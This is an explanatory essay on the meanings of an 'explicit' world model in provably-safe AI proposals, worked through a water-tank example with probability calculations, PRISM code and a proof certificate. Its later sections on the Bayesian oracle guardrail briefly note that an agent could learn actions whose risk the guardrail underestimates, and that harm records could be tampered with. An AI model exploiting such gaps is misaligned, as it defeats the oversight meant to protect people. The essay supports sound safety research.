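# Three meanings of an "explicit" world model in AI safety proposals, and which one each safety claim needs

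## What a world model does in a safety argument, and three meanings of "explicit"

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a description of an environment that a person or machine can use to predict the effects of an action before anyone takes it. The idea is older than the field. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out alternatives on it. Control engineers have long used such models, and the large AI laboratories now want to build them into robots and general-purpose agents.

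AI safety researchers also want to use world models as a premise in an argument that an AI system will not do serious harm. In such an argument, a world model is a written or learned description used to predict what would happen in the world if the system gave a certain output. Some proposals describe their model as explicit, or require it to be. "Explicit" can mean that one can compute the model's probabilities, that the model consists of symbols or code, or that people can read and check it. A model may have one of these properties without the others, so readers judging a proposal need to find out which property its safety claim depends on.

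### The three-part argument

In a simple example, an AI system controls the pump of a water tank with levels 0 to 3. The water starts at level 1, and the tank overflows at level 3 and stays there. The AI system proposes a pump setting. Under that setting, the level rises by 1 each hour with probability 0.2, falls by 1 with probability 0.3 (though never below 0), and otherwise does not change. This description is the world model. A safety specification is a formal statement of which effects on the world are acceptable, for example that the tank may overflow within two hours with probability at most 0.05. A verifier is a program or procedure that shows, relative to the world model, that the system meets its specification. Here, simple arithmetic is enough. The water can reach level 3 within two hours only by rising in both hours, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This is below the 0.05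 limit, so the setting meets the specification.

The Guaranteed Safe AI proposals, which also grade world models by level, all have these three parts. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the British research funder ARIA, describes how the parts would work at full scale. Human experts, with AI assistance, write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and state the safety criteria in its terms. Another AI component searches for a proof that the system keeps the probability of harm under a bound. It records the proof as a certificate, which a simple program can check without repeating the search. Nobody has to trust the component that found the proof, because a faulty proof fails the check.

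Dalrymple's reason for taking this trouble is the weakness of testing. An evaluation puts a finite set of questions to an AI model, and users may then ask something else. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke unsafe outputs, ends when the people run out of time or ideas. He would prefer a claim about every member of an infinite family of starting conditions. In symbols, for every starting condition *c* in a stated set,

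P<sub>M</sub>(harm | S, c) ≤ p,

where S is the AI system, p is the largest probability of harm anyone will tolerate, and M is the world model.

Such a claim requires M, because a specification that forbids flooding in a street needs some account of how pump settings lead to water there. By contrast, the claim that an image classifier keeps its answer when a few pixels change can be stated using only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

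The subscript M also indicates that the guarantee covers only the model. The proof checker confirms that the bound follows from the model, not that the model describes the tank accurately. If the model leaves out a leaking valve, the proof remains valid but the street may still flood. Dalrymple therefore treats the model as the "root of trust" for the whole certification and asks that teams of people audit it.

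### What else goes by the name "world model"

A safety proposal may borrow its world model from another branch of AI, where the term means something different. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works that has not yet passed peer review, found that the term's technical meaning varies considerably between fields. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, it means learned dynamics that let an agent simulate possible futures before it acts. In computer vision it often means a generator of video or 3D scenes, and in work on language agents it often means a simulation in text. A vision researcher may judge a world model by how its frames look, and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether an agent does better with it, so their reported progress may not be comparable.

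Another survey of the field, *World Models* (2026), found no universally accepted definition. It proposed separating predictive world models, which forecast states given actions, from simulators, which generate realistic sensory data. A video generator can be called a world model because it scores well on a standard measure of realism, even if it takes no actions as input. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) instead placed the disagreement between those who want a world model mainly to understand the present situation and those who want it mainly to predict. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) probably uses the term most broadly, for anything a system has learned about how its environment is built, what state it is in or how it changes, provided this helps the system to understand, predict or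 decide.

Much of this is no use in a safety argument. A video generator that takes no actions as input cannot show what a pump setting leads to. Models that do take actions have a subtler problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that decides which action is safe. MuZero, a planning system the paper cites, learns only the quantities its search needs and does not reconstruct what it observes. An agent with such a model might run the pump efficiently while nothing in the model corresponds to the water level, and then nobody could state the specification in the model's terms.

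### Three meanings of "explicit"

**Tractable probability.** In statistics and machine learning, "explicit" usually concerns probabilities. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) adopts Diggle and Gratton's 1984 distinction between prescribed models, which give an explicit formula for the distribution of the data, and implicit models, which give only a procedure for producing data. A neural network that turns random noise into an image is an implicit model. The network determines how probable each image is, but calculating that probability requires integrating over all the noise that leads to the image, which is intractable for deep networks.

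A written formula does not guarantee that one can compute a probability from it either. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) divides "explicit density" models into those whose density one can compute and those whose density one can only approximate. A bound on the probability of harm requires the computed value, so the useful meaning of "explicit" is the narrower one, that the model can return the probability (or density) of a given outcome with a practical amount of computation. A model that can produce example outcomes but cannot do this is a sampler. Producing examples is not a defect in itself, since some models offer both a density and an easy way to draw from it, as *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) observes.

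**Symbolic form.** Researchers who build simulators use "explicit" differently. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism*, call a world model explicit when people have programmed its dynamics into an executable simulator, and implicit when the dynamics are in the parameters of a learned model. This usage concerns what the model is made of. A model has symbolic form if it is a program, formula or graph whose variables are named and whose rules have a defined mathematical meaning. The test is whether those rules are written in a language precise enough for a proof tool to take the text as input.

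**Human readability.** A proof tool can process text that no human could follow, so Dalrymple separately requires that people can understand his modelling language and that formal methods apply to it. Readability depends on who is reading and how long they have. A model that a hydraulic engineer can follow in a week may be opaque to a safety inspector with an afternoon. The test is therefore whether specified people, in a specified time, can predict the model's outputs for cases they have not seen and find its faults.

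Authors often combine symbolic form and readability without distinguishing them. Chen and colleagues describe hand-built simulators as "executable, transparent" representations, and Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, define their world model as an "explicit, human-readable program" over named quantities. Combining the two is reasonable for a short program, but it leaves out probability. In Schwoebel and colleagues' framework, a world with randomness takes a random seed, and each seed yields one replayable outcome. A reader may understand every line of such a program and still need a lot of computation to learn how probable an outcome is over all the seeds.

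### Two uses to set aside

Some writers call a world model explicit whenever an agent has one as a separate component. A model-based agent predicts the consequences of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. A model-free agent has no separate predictor and learns directly which actions lead to reward. In the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended agents without a world model, arguing that explicit representations get in the way. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that the distinction is less sharp than it looks. It proves, within a particular mathematical framework, that anyone who has a sufficiently general agent's policy and knows the agent's goals can construct an approximate model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random,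 though the model recovered from them is less accurate.

That debate is about whether a model exists and where, so it leaves open what the model is like. The predictor in a model-based agent counts as explicit in this usage even if it is a neural network whose internal state nobody can interpret.

The other use comes from model checking, in which a program determines whether a formal model can reach a bad state. An explicit-state checker stores and visits the states one at a time (level 0, level 1 and so on). A symbolic checker uses formulas to handle sets of states together, so "level below 3" stands for three states. In that field "explicit" is the opposite of "symbolic", but the two words describe how the checker works, and both kinds of checker need a model in symbolic form.

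### One tank in five versions

The tank model can take many shapes with the same content. Its shortest complete description is a table, in which each row gives the level now and each column the level an hour later:

| Level now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A short program holds the same information:

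```
def next_hour(level):
    if level == 3: return {3: 1.0}
    if level == 0: return {0: 0.8, 1: 0.2}
    return {level-1: 0.3, level: 0.5, level+1: 0.2}
```

Both versions pass all three tests, if the reader for the readability test is a plant engineer with an hour to spare.

Suppose someone trains a small neural network to take the level as input and output the probabilities of a fall, of no change and of a rise, until it agrees with the table to six decimal places. With eight hidden units, it has 43 adjustable numbers. It passes the test for tractable probability as easily as the table does. It fails the test for symbolic form because the eight intermediate quantities stand for nothing anyone has named, and the rule that the level never drops below 0 isn't written anywhere as a rule. A critic could dispute that verdict, since the network's arithmetic is well defined and tools exist that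 prove things about small networks. The engineer can't make sense of the 43 numbers. She can query the network at all four levels and write down the answers, but then she is reading the table. Querying every case also quickly becomes impractical for larger systems, since twenty connected tanks have about a trillion combinations of levels.

The sampler is a sealed program that takes a level and returns only one level for the next hour, drawn at random with the right frequencies. Ten thousand calls from level 1 would put the water at level 2 about 2,000 times, which lets the engineer estimate the probability of a rise as 0.2, give or take 0.008. The sampler itself returns no probability, and as delivered it fails all three tests. If the supplier adds the source code, the sampler becomes symbolic and, because the code is short, readable. For a tank this simple, the engineer could then read the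 probabilities off the code, but this is harder with larger simulators. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan name climate and weather, population genetics and ecology as fields where scientists understand the mechanism well enough to write a simulator directly, and where a model that only generates data is the natural choice.

The last version is a program of several thousand lines, in which every variable has a declared name and every line has a defined effect. It returns exactly the probabilities in the table, but only after working through hundreds of special cases that mostly cancel one another out. A proof tool can take the program as input, but the engineer could not work out in her hour what it will return for level 2, or notice if someone had altered a line.

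| Version | Tractable probability | Symbolic form | Human readability (plant engineer, one hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small neural network | Yes | No | No |
| Sampler, sealed | No | No | No |
| Long obscure program | Yes | Yes | No |

These verdicts apply only to the next hour. It is harder to tell whether we can also use a model to calculate, without too much computation, the probability of an overflow at some point over many hours.

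### Faithfulness

All five versions describe the same behaviour, so if one is wrong about the real tank, they all are. Suppose a valve sticks, and the real water level rises with probability 0.4 each hour. The probability of an overflow within two hours is then 0.16, more than three times what the specification allows, but the proof that it is 0.04 in the model is still valid. Agreement between the world model and the world is called faithfulness, and being explicit in any of the three senses does not guarantee it. Readability can help, since an engineer who understands the table may spot the error, but only if she already knows that the valve sticks.

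Schwoebel and colleagues describe a system in which a language model writes the program for a simulated world. The system accepts the program if it has the required form and runs on a set of test cases without breaking the conditions declared for that world. A second language model may also review it. They call an accepted program verified, but acknowledge that this does not prove it equal to the domain's true dynamics. When they used a weak language model with 3 billion parameters, every program it wrote passed the checks, but none matched the reference rules in every branch.

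Evidence that a model is faithful has to come from the world, and the kind of evidence depends on the model. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may carry explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator relies on assumptions about its data and how far it generalizes. For the tank, the obvious evidence is a log of hourly levels. If the model is faithful, the level should rise in about 200 of every 1,000 hours that begin below level 3. A log showing 400 rises would be evidence against the table, the network and the obscure program alike.

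## Checking whether the model gives the probabilities the argument uses

The specification for the water tank limits the probability of an overflow, so anyone using the tank model in a safety argument has to compute that probability from the model. This can be hard even when the model returns other probabilities immediately.

### A course of events, an event and a condition

Suppose the water is at level 1 and the engineer wants the probability of an overflow within three hours. The probability of a single course of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which for the course 1-2-3 is 0.04, as before. The water can also take all three hours to overflow. The level may stay at 1 for an hour and then rise twice (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02), or rise, stay at 2 for an hour and rise again (also 0.02). The event probability of an overflow within three hours is the sum of these three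 probabilities, 0.08, which is twice the probability of the shortest course.

A conditional probability is a ratio of two event probabilities. If the engineer sees that the water has risen to level 2 after the first hour, she can ignore every course that began differently. The courses that begin with a rise and lead to an overflow have a total probability of 0.06, and a rise in the first hour has probability 0.2, so the probability of an overflow is now 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor of a running system needs probabilities like this. An investigator also needs them to reason backwards from an overflow. Given that one occurred, the probability that the level rose in the first hour is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75.

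In papers, "explicit density" and "tractable likelihood" usually mean that one can compute the probability of a single, fully described outcome, but a safety specification nearly always limits the probability of an event, which is a set of outcomes.

### Learned models with and without a density

Statisticians have long worked with models whose likelihood (the probability a model gives to the observed data) they cannot write down. Diggle and Gratton (1984) called these implicit models, to distinguish them from prescribed models. Their examples included assays in which each subject either responds to a dose or does not, and the spatial pattern of certain cells in a rabbit's retina. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* sorts neural networks similarly, by how each type represents its density.

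Autoregressive networks are the clearest case of a tractable density. They split an outcome into parts and predict each part from the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is a product:

p(x) = p(x<sub>1</sub>) × p(x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>) × … × p(x<sub>n</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n−1</sub>).

Language models such as GPT-3 belong here, as *At the Dawn of Generative AI Era* (2024) classifies them. One can compute the probability that such a model assigns to any given text. The probability of an event is harder to compute. For example, the probability that a text of 100 word fragments contains a dangerous instruction is a sum over all the texts of that length that contain one, and a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments allows about 10<sup>470</sup> texts of that length. This is also a probability about text, and the probability that a language model writes "the tank overflowed"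 may differ from the probability that the tank overflows.

Normalizing flows take a simple random variable z and pass it through an invertible function g. To find the density of an outcome x, one runs the function backwards and corrects for the stretching:

p(x) = p<sub>z</sub>(g<sup>−1</sup>(x)) × |det(∂g<sup>−1</sup>/∂x)|.

For instance, doubling every number spreads the same probability over twice the length, which halves the density. The method requires g to be invertible and z to have as many dimensions as x.

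A variational autoencoder also starts from hidden random variables but drops the requirement that the function be invertible. Its density is then impractical to compute, so developers train the network on a lower bound instead. A lower bound on the probability of a harmful outcome doesn't limit the risk, because the bound could be one in a million when the model's actual probability is one in a thousand. A lower bound on the probability of safe outcomes would be more useful, because subtracting it from one gives an upper bound on the probability of harm. But calculating it requires adding up the bounds for all safe outcomes, and the gaps between those bounds and the model's actual probabilities add up too.

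Generative adversarial networks don't provide a probability density. A generator turns noise into examples, such as images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan show that if the discriminator has trained on equal numbers of real and generated examples and gives probability D that an example is real, then D / (1 − D) estimates the ratio of the real density to the generator's density at that point. This ratio is enough to train the generator, but one can calculate the generator's density from it only if one already knows the real density.

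Diffusion models, which Goodfellow's classification leaves out, are harder to classify. They turn noise into data through many small steps, usually with fresh randomness at each step. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) notes that one cannot evaluate the density of this random process exactly. But *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) had already shown that every diffusion process has a deterministic counterpart, the probability flow ODE (ordinary differential equation), with the same distribution at every moment. One can calculate a data point's log density by following the point along its deterministic path and adding up the changes in log density. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) derives this calculation in full.

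The two processes match exactly only if the neural network has learned the required quantity exactly. Otherwise the random and deterministic versions can define different distributions, and the 2022 paper found that the usual training objective does not guarantee that the deterministic version stays close to the data. A safety case that took its samples from the random version and its densities from the deterministic one would be using two models, so the densities might not match the distribution the samples came from.

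Computing a density in this way takes far more compute than drawing a sample, according to *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025), and making generators faster often removes the ability to compute the density. *FestDPO* (2026) observes that many generators that need only a few steps are implicit. *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (2026) gives one reason, which is that nothing in their architecture guarantees that they are invertible. Both this paper and *Joint Distillation* respond by training a network to output a likelihood along with the sample. In *Joint Distillation*, a two-step generator that used these fast likelihoods to improve its images scored better on a standard measure of realism than a 1,024-step model of the same size. However, the network's output is only an estimate of the density. Likelihoods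 with some error can still be used to pick better images, but a proof would need a bound on that error.

### Simulators people write by hand

Many hand-written simulators lack a usable density too. Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, describe a simulator as a program that takes parameters θ, draws a series of hidden random values z and produces data x. Its likelihood is an integral over every way the program could have run:

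p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, z | θ) dz.

In particle physics, θ may consist of a few masses and coupling strengths that any physicist can interpret, while the detector simulation has billions of hidden variables. Such a program passes the test for symbolic form but fails the one for tractable probability. The same happens on a much smaller scale in *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017), which uses a path planner that makes thousands of internal random choices. Calculating the probability that the planner outputs a given path requires an intractable integral.

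Scientists can estimate the posterior, the weights to give rival theories after seeing the data, without calculating the likelihood. In approximate Bayesian computation, they draw a candidate value for the parameters, run the simulator, and keep the candidate if the simulated data are close enough to the real data. An engineer whose log shows three rises in ten hours could draw a rise probability at random, simulate ten hours, keep the value if the simulation also shows three rises, and repeat. The values she keeps follow the posterior. Continuous measurements never match exactly, so she would have to accept near misses, and a looser tolerance gives a worse approximation. Cranmer and colleagues add that the number of simulations can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. Newer methods train neural networks on simulated data to estimate the posterior, but *Simulation-Based Inference*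 (2025) reports that they can be sensitive to errors in the simulator.

A model can be readable even when its probabilities are hard to compute. In Murphy's (2026) *Model Discovery Agent*, a language model proposes scientific models made of named mechanisms, such as particular ion channels in a neuron. Numerical methods then fit the models, weigh them against the data and choose the next experiment. Murphy notes that the step from one hidden state to the next "may be an implicit distribution", which one can sample from but not evaluate. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is known, one run of the equations gives the likelihood exactly. If the dynamics are random, Murphy estimates the likelihood with a particle filter, which runs 128 copies of the simulation in parallel. At each observation, the filter scores every copy by how well it fits, then resamples the copies in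 proportion to their scores. The product of the average scores is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood.

A developer who insisted on an exact likelihood would have kept the deterministic models, which were easier to evaluate but predicted worse. Murphy tested deterministic and stochastic models on six simulated neurons whose ion channels open and close partly at random, and the stochastic models did much better overall. For one neuron, after ten recorded experiments, the normalized error on 24 new ones was 0.38 for the stochastic model and 7.41 for the deterministic model.

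A simulator can return probabilities as well as samples. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes a symbolic world model made of weighted laws, each of which predicts some observable quantities. Combining the laws gives a probability distribution for each quantity at the next step. Finding the probability of an outcome many steps ahead still requires summing over the possible paths to it, or simulating repeatedly.

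### What an event probability costs

For the tank, the sum over courses takes little computation because the next level depends only on the present one. Instead of listing the courses, the engineer can keep four probabilities, one for each level the water might now be at, and update them every hour with eight multiplications. After 24 hours and about 200 multiplications, she finds that the pump setting that satisfied the two-hour limit has a 0.497 probability of an overflow within a day, which means it floods the street about every other day.

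This shortcut fails if the next level depends on the whole history, for example because each movement wears the pump in a way that depends on all the earlier ones. Courses that reach the same level can no longer share a calculation. With three possible movements an hour, a day may have 3<sup>24</sup>, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>11</sup>, courses. A computer that handled a billion of them per second would need nearly five minutes. A week may have about 10<sup>80</sup>, which is too many to sum, even though calculating the probability of any single course takes only 168 multiplications.

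General results show that clever algorithms cannot always help. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which a small table gives the probabilities of each variable for every combination of its parents' values. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing event probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The proof relies on the fact that any logical formula with n yes-or-no variables can be turned into a network with small, readable tables, where a fair coin decides each variable and a final variable is true exactly when the formula is true. The probability of the final variable is the number of coin results that satisfy the formula, divided by 2<sup>n</sup>. Finding out whether this probability is above zero therefore means finding out whether the formula can be satisfied at all, which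 is already known to be NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating conditional probabilities is NP-hard.

These results concern the worst case. Networks shaped like chains or trees often allow fast calculation, and the tank's network is a chain. A developer can also restrict the model in advance so that the sums stay fast to compute. Probabilistic circuits do this by combining simple one-variable distributions through products and weighted sums. The inputs of a product must have no variables in common, and the inputs of a sum must all cover the same variables. To sum over all values of a variable, one replaces its simple distributions with 1 and evaluates the circuit once. A conditional probability takes two evaluations, each in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

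Whether this helps depends on the event. The tank stays at level 3 once it has overflowed, so "overflow within a day" is the same as "level 3 at hour 24", which involves only one variable. But "the level rose in more hours than it fell" depends on all 24 hours, so the modeller would have to add a running count as another variable or build a second circuit that is compatible with the first. Some distributions also have no small circuit.

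### What samples buy

Simulation avoids the sum over courses. Running 10,000 simulated three-hour runs of the tank would estimate the overflow probability as 0.08, within about 0.005, and the number of runs needed for this accuracy does not depend on how many courses there are. A sampler is therefore good enough for many engineering questions.

Repeated runs are less useful when harm is rare. If harm has probability p in each run, the probability that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is about 0.05 when p = 3/n. After n runs without harm, we can therefore be 95% confident that the probability of harm in the model is below about 3/n. To support a bound of one in a million, the engineer needs about 3 million runs without harm. At one second per run, that takes about five weeks on a single machine, which may be practical for a model of a tank but not for a detailed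 simulation of a city.

Clean runs from one starting condition also leave the others untested, and Dalrymple's bound has to cover them all. Drawing the conditions at random bounds only the average harm probability over them, and an unusually bad condition can exceed that bound. The test is weaker still when an AI system searches through many pump settings. A setting with a harm probability of exactly 3/n causes no harm in n runs about one time in twenty, so if the system tries a hundred such settings, about five will pass. This is one reason a confidence level is weaker than the proof certificate Dalrymple asks for.

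Estimating conditional probabilities by simulation uses up samples quickly. If an engineer wants the risk given a sensor reading that occurs in one run out of a thousand, simple simulation discards the other 999. Engineers can instead steer the simulation towards rare cases and weight each run to correct the result. The weight is the probability of the run's steps under the real model divided by their probability under the steered one. The method therefore can't use the sealed sampler, which doesn't return step probabilities.

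### Weighing two theories

Now suppose the engineer has two theories of the pump instead of one model. In both, the level falls with probability 0.3, but it rises with probability 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other. She gives them equal prior weight. For ten hours, all of which began below level 3, she logged only whether the level rose. It rose in three of them.

A theory's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data. Under the first theory, a log with three rises in particular hours has probability 0.2<sup>3</sup> × 0.8<sup>7</sup>, and under the second it has probability 0.4<sup>3</sup> × 0.6<sup>7</sup>.

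| Theory | Prior weight | Probability of the log | Posterior weight | Overflow within three hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.00168 | 0.484 | 0.08 |
| Rise 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.00179 | 0.516 | 0.256 |

Averaging the overflow probabilities with the posterior weights gives 0.171. The cautious alternative is to take the highest probability among theories that are still plausible, which is 0.256. If the specification allows an overflow probability of up to 0.2, the setting passes on the average but fails on the cautious value. The average is the better estimate for someone who trusts the weights. Using the cautious value guards against the worse theory turning out to be true, but it may rule out acceptable settings.

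The calculation uses each theory twice, once for the probability of the recorded data and once for the probability of an overflow, and a model that supplies one may not supply the other. Murphy points out that his system spreads all the weight over the models proposed so far and reserves none for a model that nobody has thought of. Its language model may also set the ranges of a model's parameters after seeing the data, and a narrow range around a good fit can inflate the support for that model. He describes the results as approximate weights for prediction and does not claim that they are calibrated probabilities of having found the true mechanism. Such weights may be good enough for forecasting blood sugar, but a bound on harm that relies on a posterior needs more than approximate weights.

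### The Bayesian oracle bound

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask when a cautious risk estimate is an upper bound on the true risk. They assume a countable list of theories, one of which generated the data and has a prior weight above zero. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action leads to harm, and they treat harm as a yes-or-no event. A guardrail can then refuse any action whose risk bound exceeds a threshold.

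Their first bound applies when observations are independent draws from one distribution and no two theories are the same. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. Once there is enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one this theory gives. In the tank, the products are 0.484 × 0.08 = 0.039 for the first theory and 0.516 × 0.256 = 0.132 for the second, so the bound is the second theory's value, 0.256. If the log grew to 100 hours with 20 rises, the second theory's weight would drop to about 0.0001 and the bound to 0.08.

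The proof works because the true theory eventually has more posterior weight than any rival. After that, a rival can have a larger product of posterior weight and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm. But the theorem gives no figure for how much data this takes, so an engineer with ten hours of readings cannot tell whether the bound applies yet.

An agent that chooses its own actions influences what it observes, so its data are not independent draws. Bengio and colleagues handle this with a fact about the posterior weight w of the true theory. If that theory generates the data, the expected value of 1/w never increases from one observation to the next. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight stays at or above δ times its prior value however long the agent runs. For the tank with δ = 0.05, the true theory's weight stays at or above 0.025 with probability at least 95%.

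This leads directly to a bound, the largest product of weight and harm divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. In the tank it comes to 0.132 / 0.025 = 5.3, which is no use as a limit on a probability. The sharper version ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all times and actions,

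P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept.

With α = 0.02, the ten-hour log keeps both pump theories and gives 0.256. The 100-hour log keeps only the first and gives 0.08.

How small α must be depends heavily on the prior weight of the true theory. With two theories, that weight is 0.5. If the list contains every program up to some length, and the true one takes 100 bits and has a prior weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>, α must be below about 4 × 10<sup>−32</sup> for 95% confidence. Nearly every theory then stays in the set unless the data count overwhelmingly against it, and a single theory that gives an action a high probability of harm can block it. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it.

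Leaving the true theory off the list is worse. Suppose the pump really raises the level with probability 0.6 and lowers it with probability 0.3. The true overflow probability for three hours is 0.432, but more data will make the engineer more confident in the theory that gives 0.256. The paper's example has a fair coin and two theories that are biased in opposite directions by the same amount. The posterior swings from near-certainty in one theory to near-certainty in the other infinitely often.

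Another difficulty is that the data on harm come from records, which can be tampered with. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and a second may predict when the records show harm. As long as the recording works, no data can separate them. If someone then tampers with the records, the data will favour the second theory. The paper proposes making α so small that both theories probably remain in the set until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then refuse the first attempt at tampering.

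### The exploding bandit

The paper tests its guardrails in a game small enough for exact calculation. An agent chooses among 10 actions for up to 25 steps. Ten yes-or-no features describe each action, and a hidden string of ten bits determines which features count toward the reward. The reward is the number of those features the chosen action has, plus random noise. If a reward exceeds a limit, set at roughly the mean reward expected from the best action, the game "explodes" and the episode ends, which the paper counts as a death. The high rewards the agent seeks can therefore also kill it. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible strings, each of them a theory, and the agent starts by giving them equal weight.

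Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with different guardrails and thresholds. A "cheating" guardrail, which used the true theory, had almost no deaths at low thresholds but many when it allowed a harm probability of 0.1 per action. Over 25 actions with a risk of 0.1 each, the probability of death is 1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 0.93. A threshold for single actions therefore doesn't limit the probability of death over a whole episode, which is what most people care about. The guardrail that used the posterior average had no deaths at low thresholds and frequent deaths at higher ones.

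The guardrail based on the sharper bound depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it relied on the most probable theories and rejected few actions, so the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward, and sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the sharper bound to the average at settings where the agent could still earn much reward.

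The theorem also guarantees very little at those settings. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005, and when α is above roughly 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test without deaths or rejections, the bound at large α exceeded the true harm probability much more often than the theorem requires, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the bound at large α was usually too low.

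A program can go through 1,024 theories one by one, and each gives the probability of an explosion by a simple formula. A realistic world model would have too many theories to list. The theories might also be too large to write out, and each might be a simulator whose event probabilities require sampling. The paper proposes training neural networks to estimate the posterior, as the Scientist AI proposal does, and searching for the cautious theory in a similar way. The theorems assume that the posterior and the cautious theory are both computed exactly. A network's estimates will have errors, and the paper leaves open how to correct for them, or how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

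## Checking whether a proof tool can work on the model

One could dispute the verdict that the small neural network lacks symbolic form, because symbolic form combines two requirements. The model's rules must have a defined mathematical meaning, and its variables must have names that the safety specification can use. A network's weights meet the first requirement, because they determine its outputs as precisely as a table would, but not the second, because no weight has a name like "level" or "overflow".

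In PRISM, a language for modelling systems with random behaviour, the tank meets both requirements:

```
dtmc
module tank
  level : [0..3] init 1;
  [] level=0 -> 0.2:(level'=1) + 0.8:(level'=0);
  [] level=1 | level=2 -> 0.2:(level'=level+1)
        + 0.3:(level'=level-1) + 0.5:(level'=level);
  [] level=3 -> (level'=3);
endmodule
```

Each rule gives a condition on the current level, then the possible next levels and their probabilities. A specification that allows at most a 0.1 probability of overflow within three hours is written as `P<=0.1 [ F<=3 level=3 ]`. A model checker can process the rules and the specification together because both use the variable `level`.

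The tank network's input and three outputs also have names, so a specification can refer to them and ignore the eight hidden quantities. A different network might take camera images of the tank as input and carry 512 unlabelled numbers from one hour to the next. Its rules would still be exact, but nothing in it would correspond to "level 3". Someone would have to train another network to estimate the level from the 512 numbers, and any proof would then be about the estimate.

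*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a test problem with this weakness. One network generates camera images of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The tools have to prove that the estimate is close to the requested distance. The proof can succeed even if the image shows the vehicle at the wrong distance, as long as the second network's error offsets the first's.

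Another problem in the competition concerns small networks that classify sentences, for example to screen questions to a medical chatbot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the property covers a 30-dimensional box containing several rewordings of one sentence. The box is defined exactly, but a rewording the researchers didn't generate may lie outside it.

### A certificate for the tank

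For the PRISM version of the tank, a certificate can be a table that gives an upper bound on the probability of an overflow for each level and number of hours left.

| Hours left | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.362 | 1 |

To check an entry, a program takes the three places the water could be an hour later, looks up their bounds in the row above, and weights them by the model's probabilities. The entry must be at least as large as the result. The calculations behind the bound for level 1 with three hours left are:

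- level 2, one hour left: 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.2
- level 2, two hours left: 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.3
- level 1, two hours left: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.04
- level 1, three hours left: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.08

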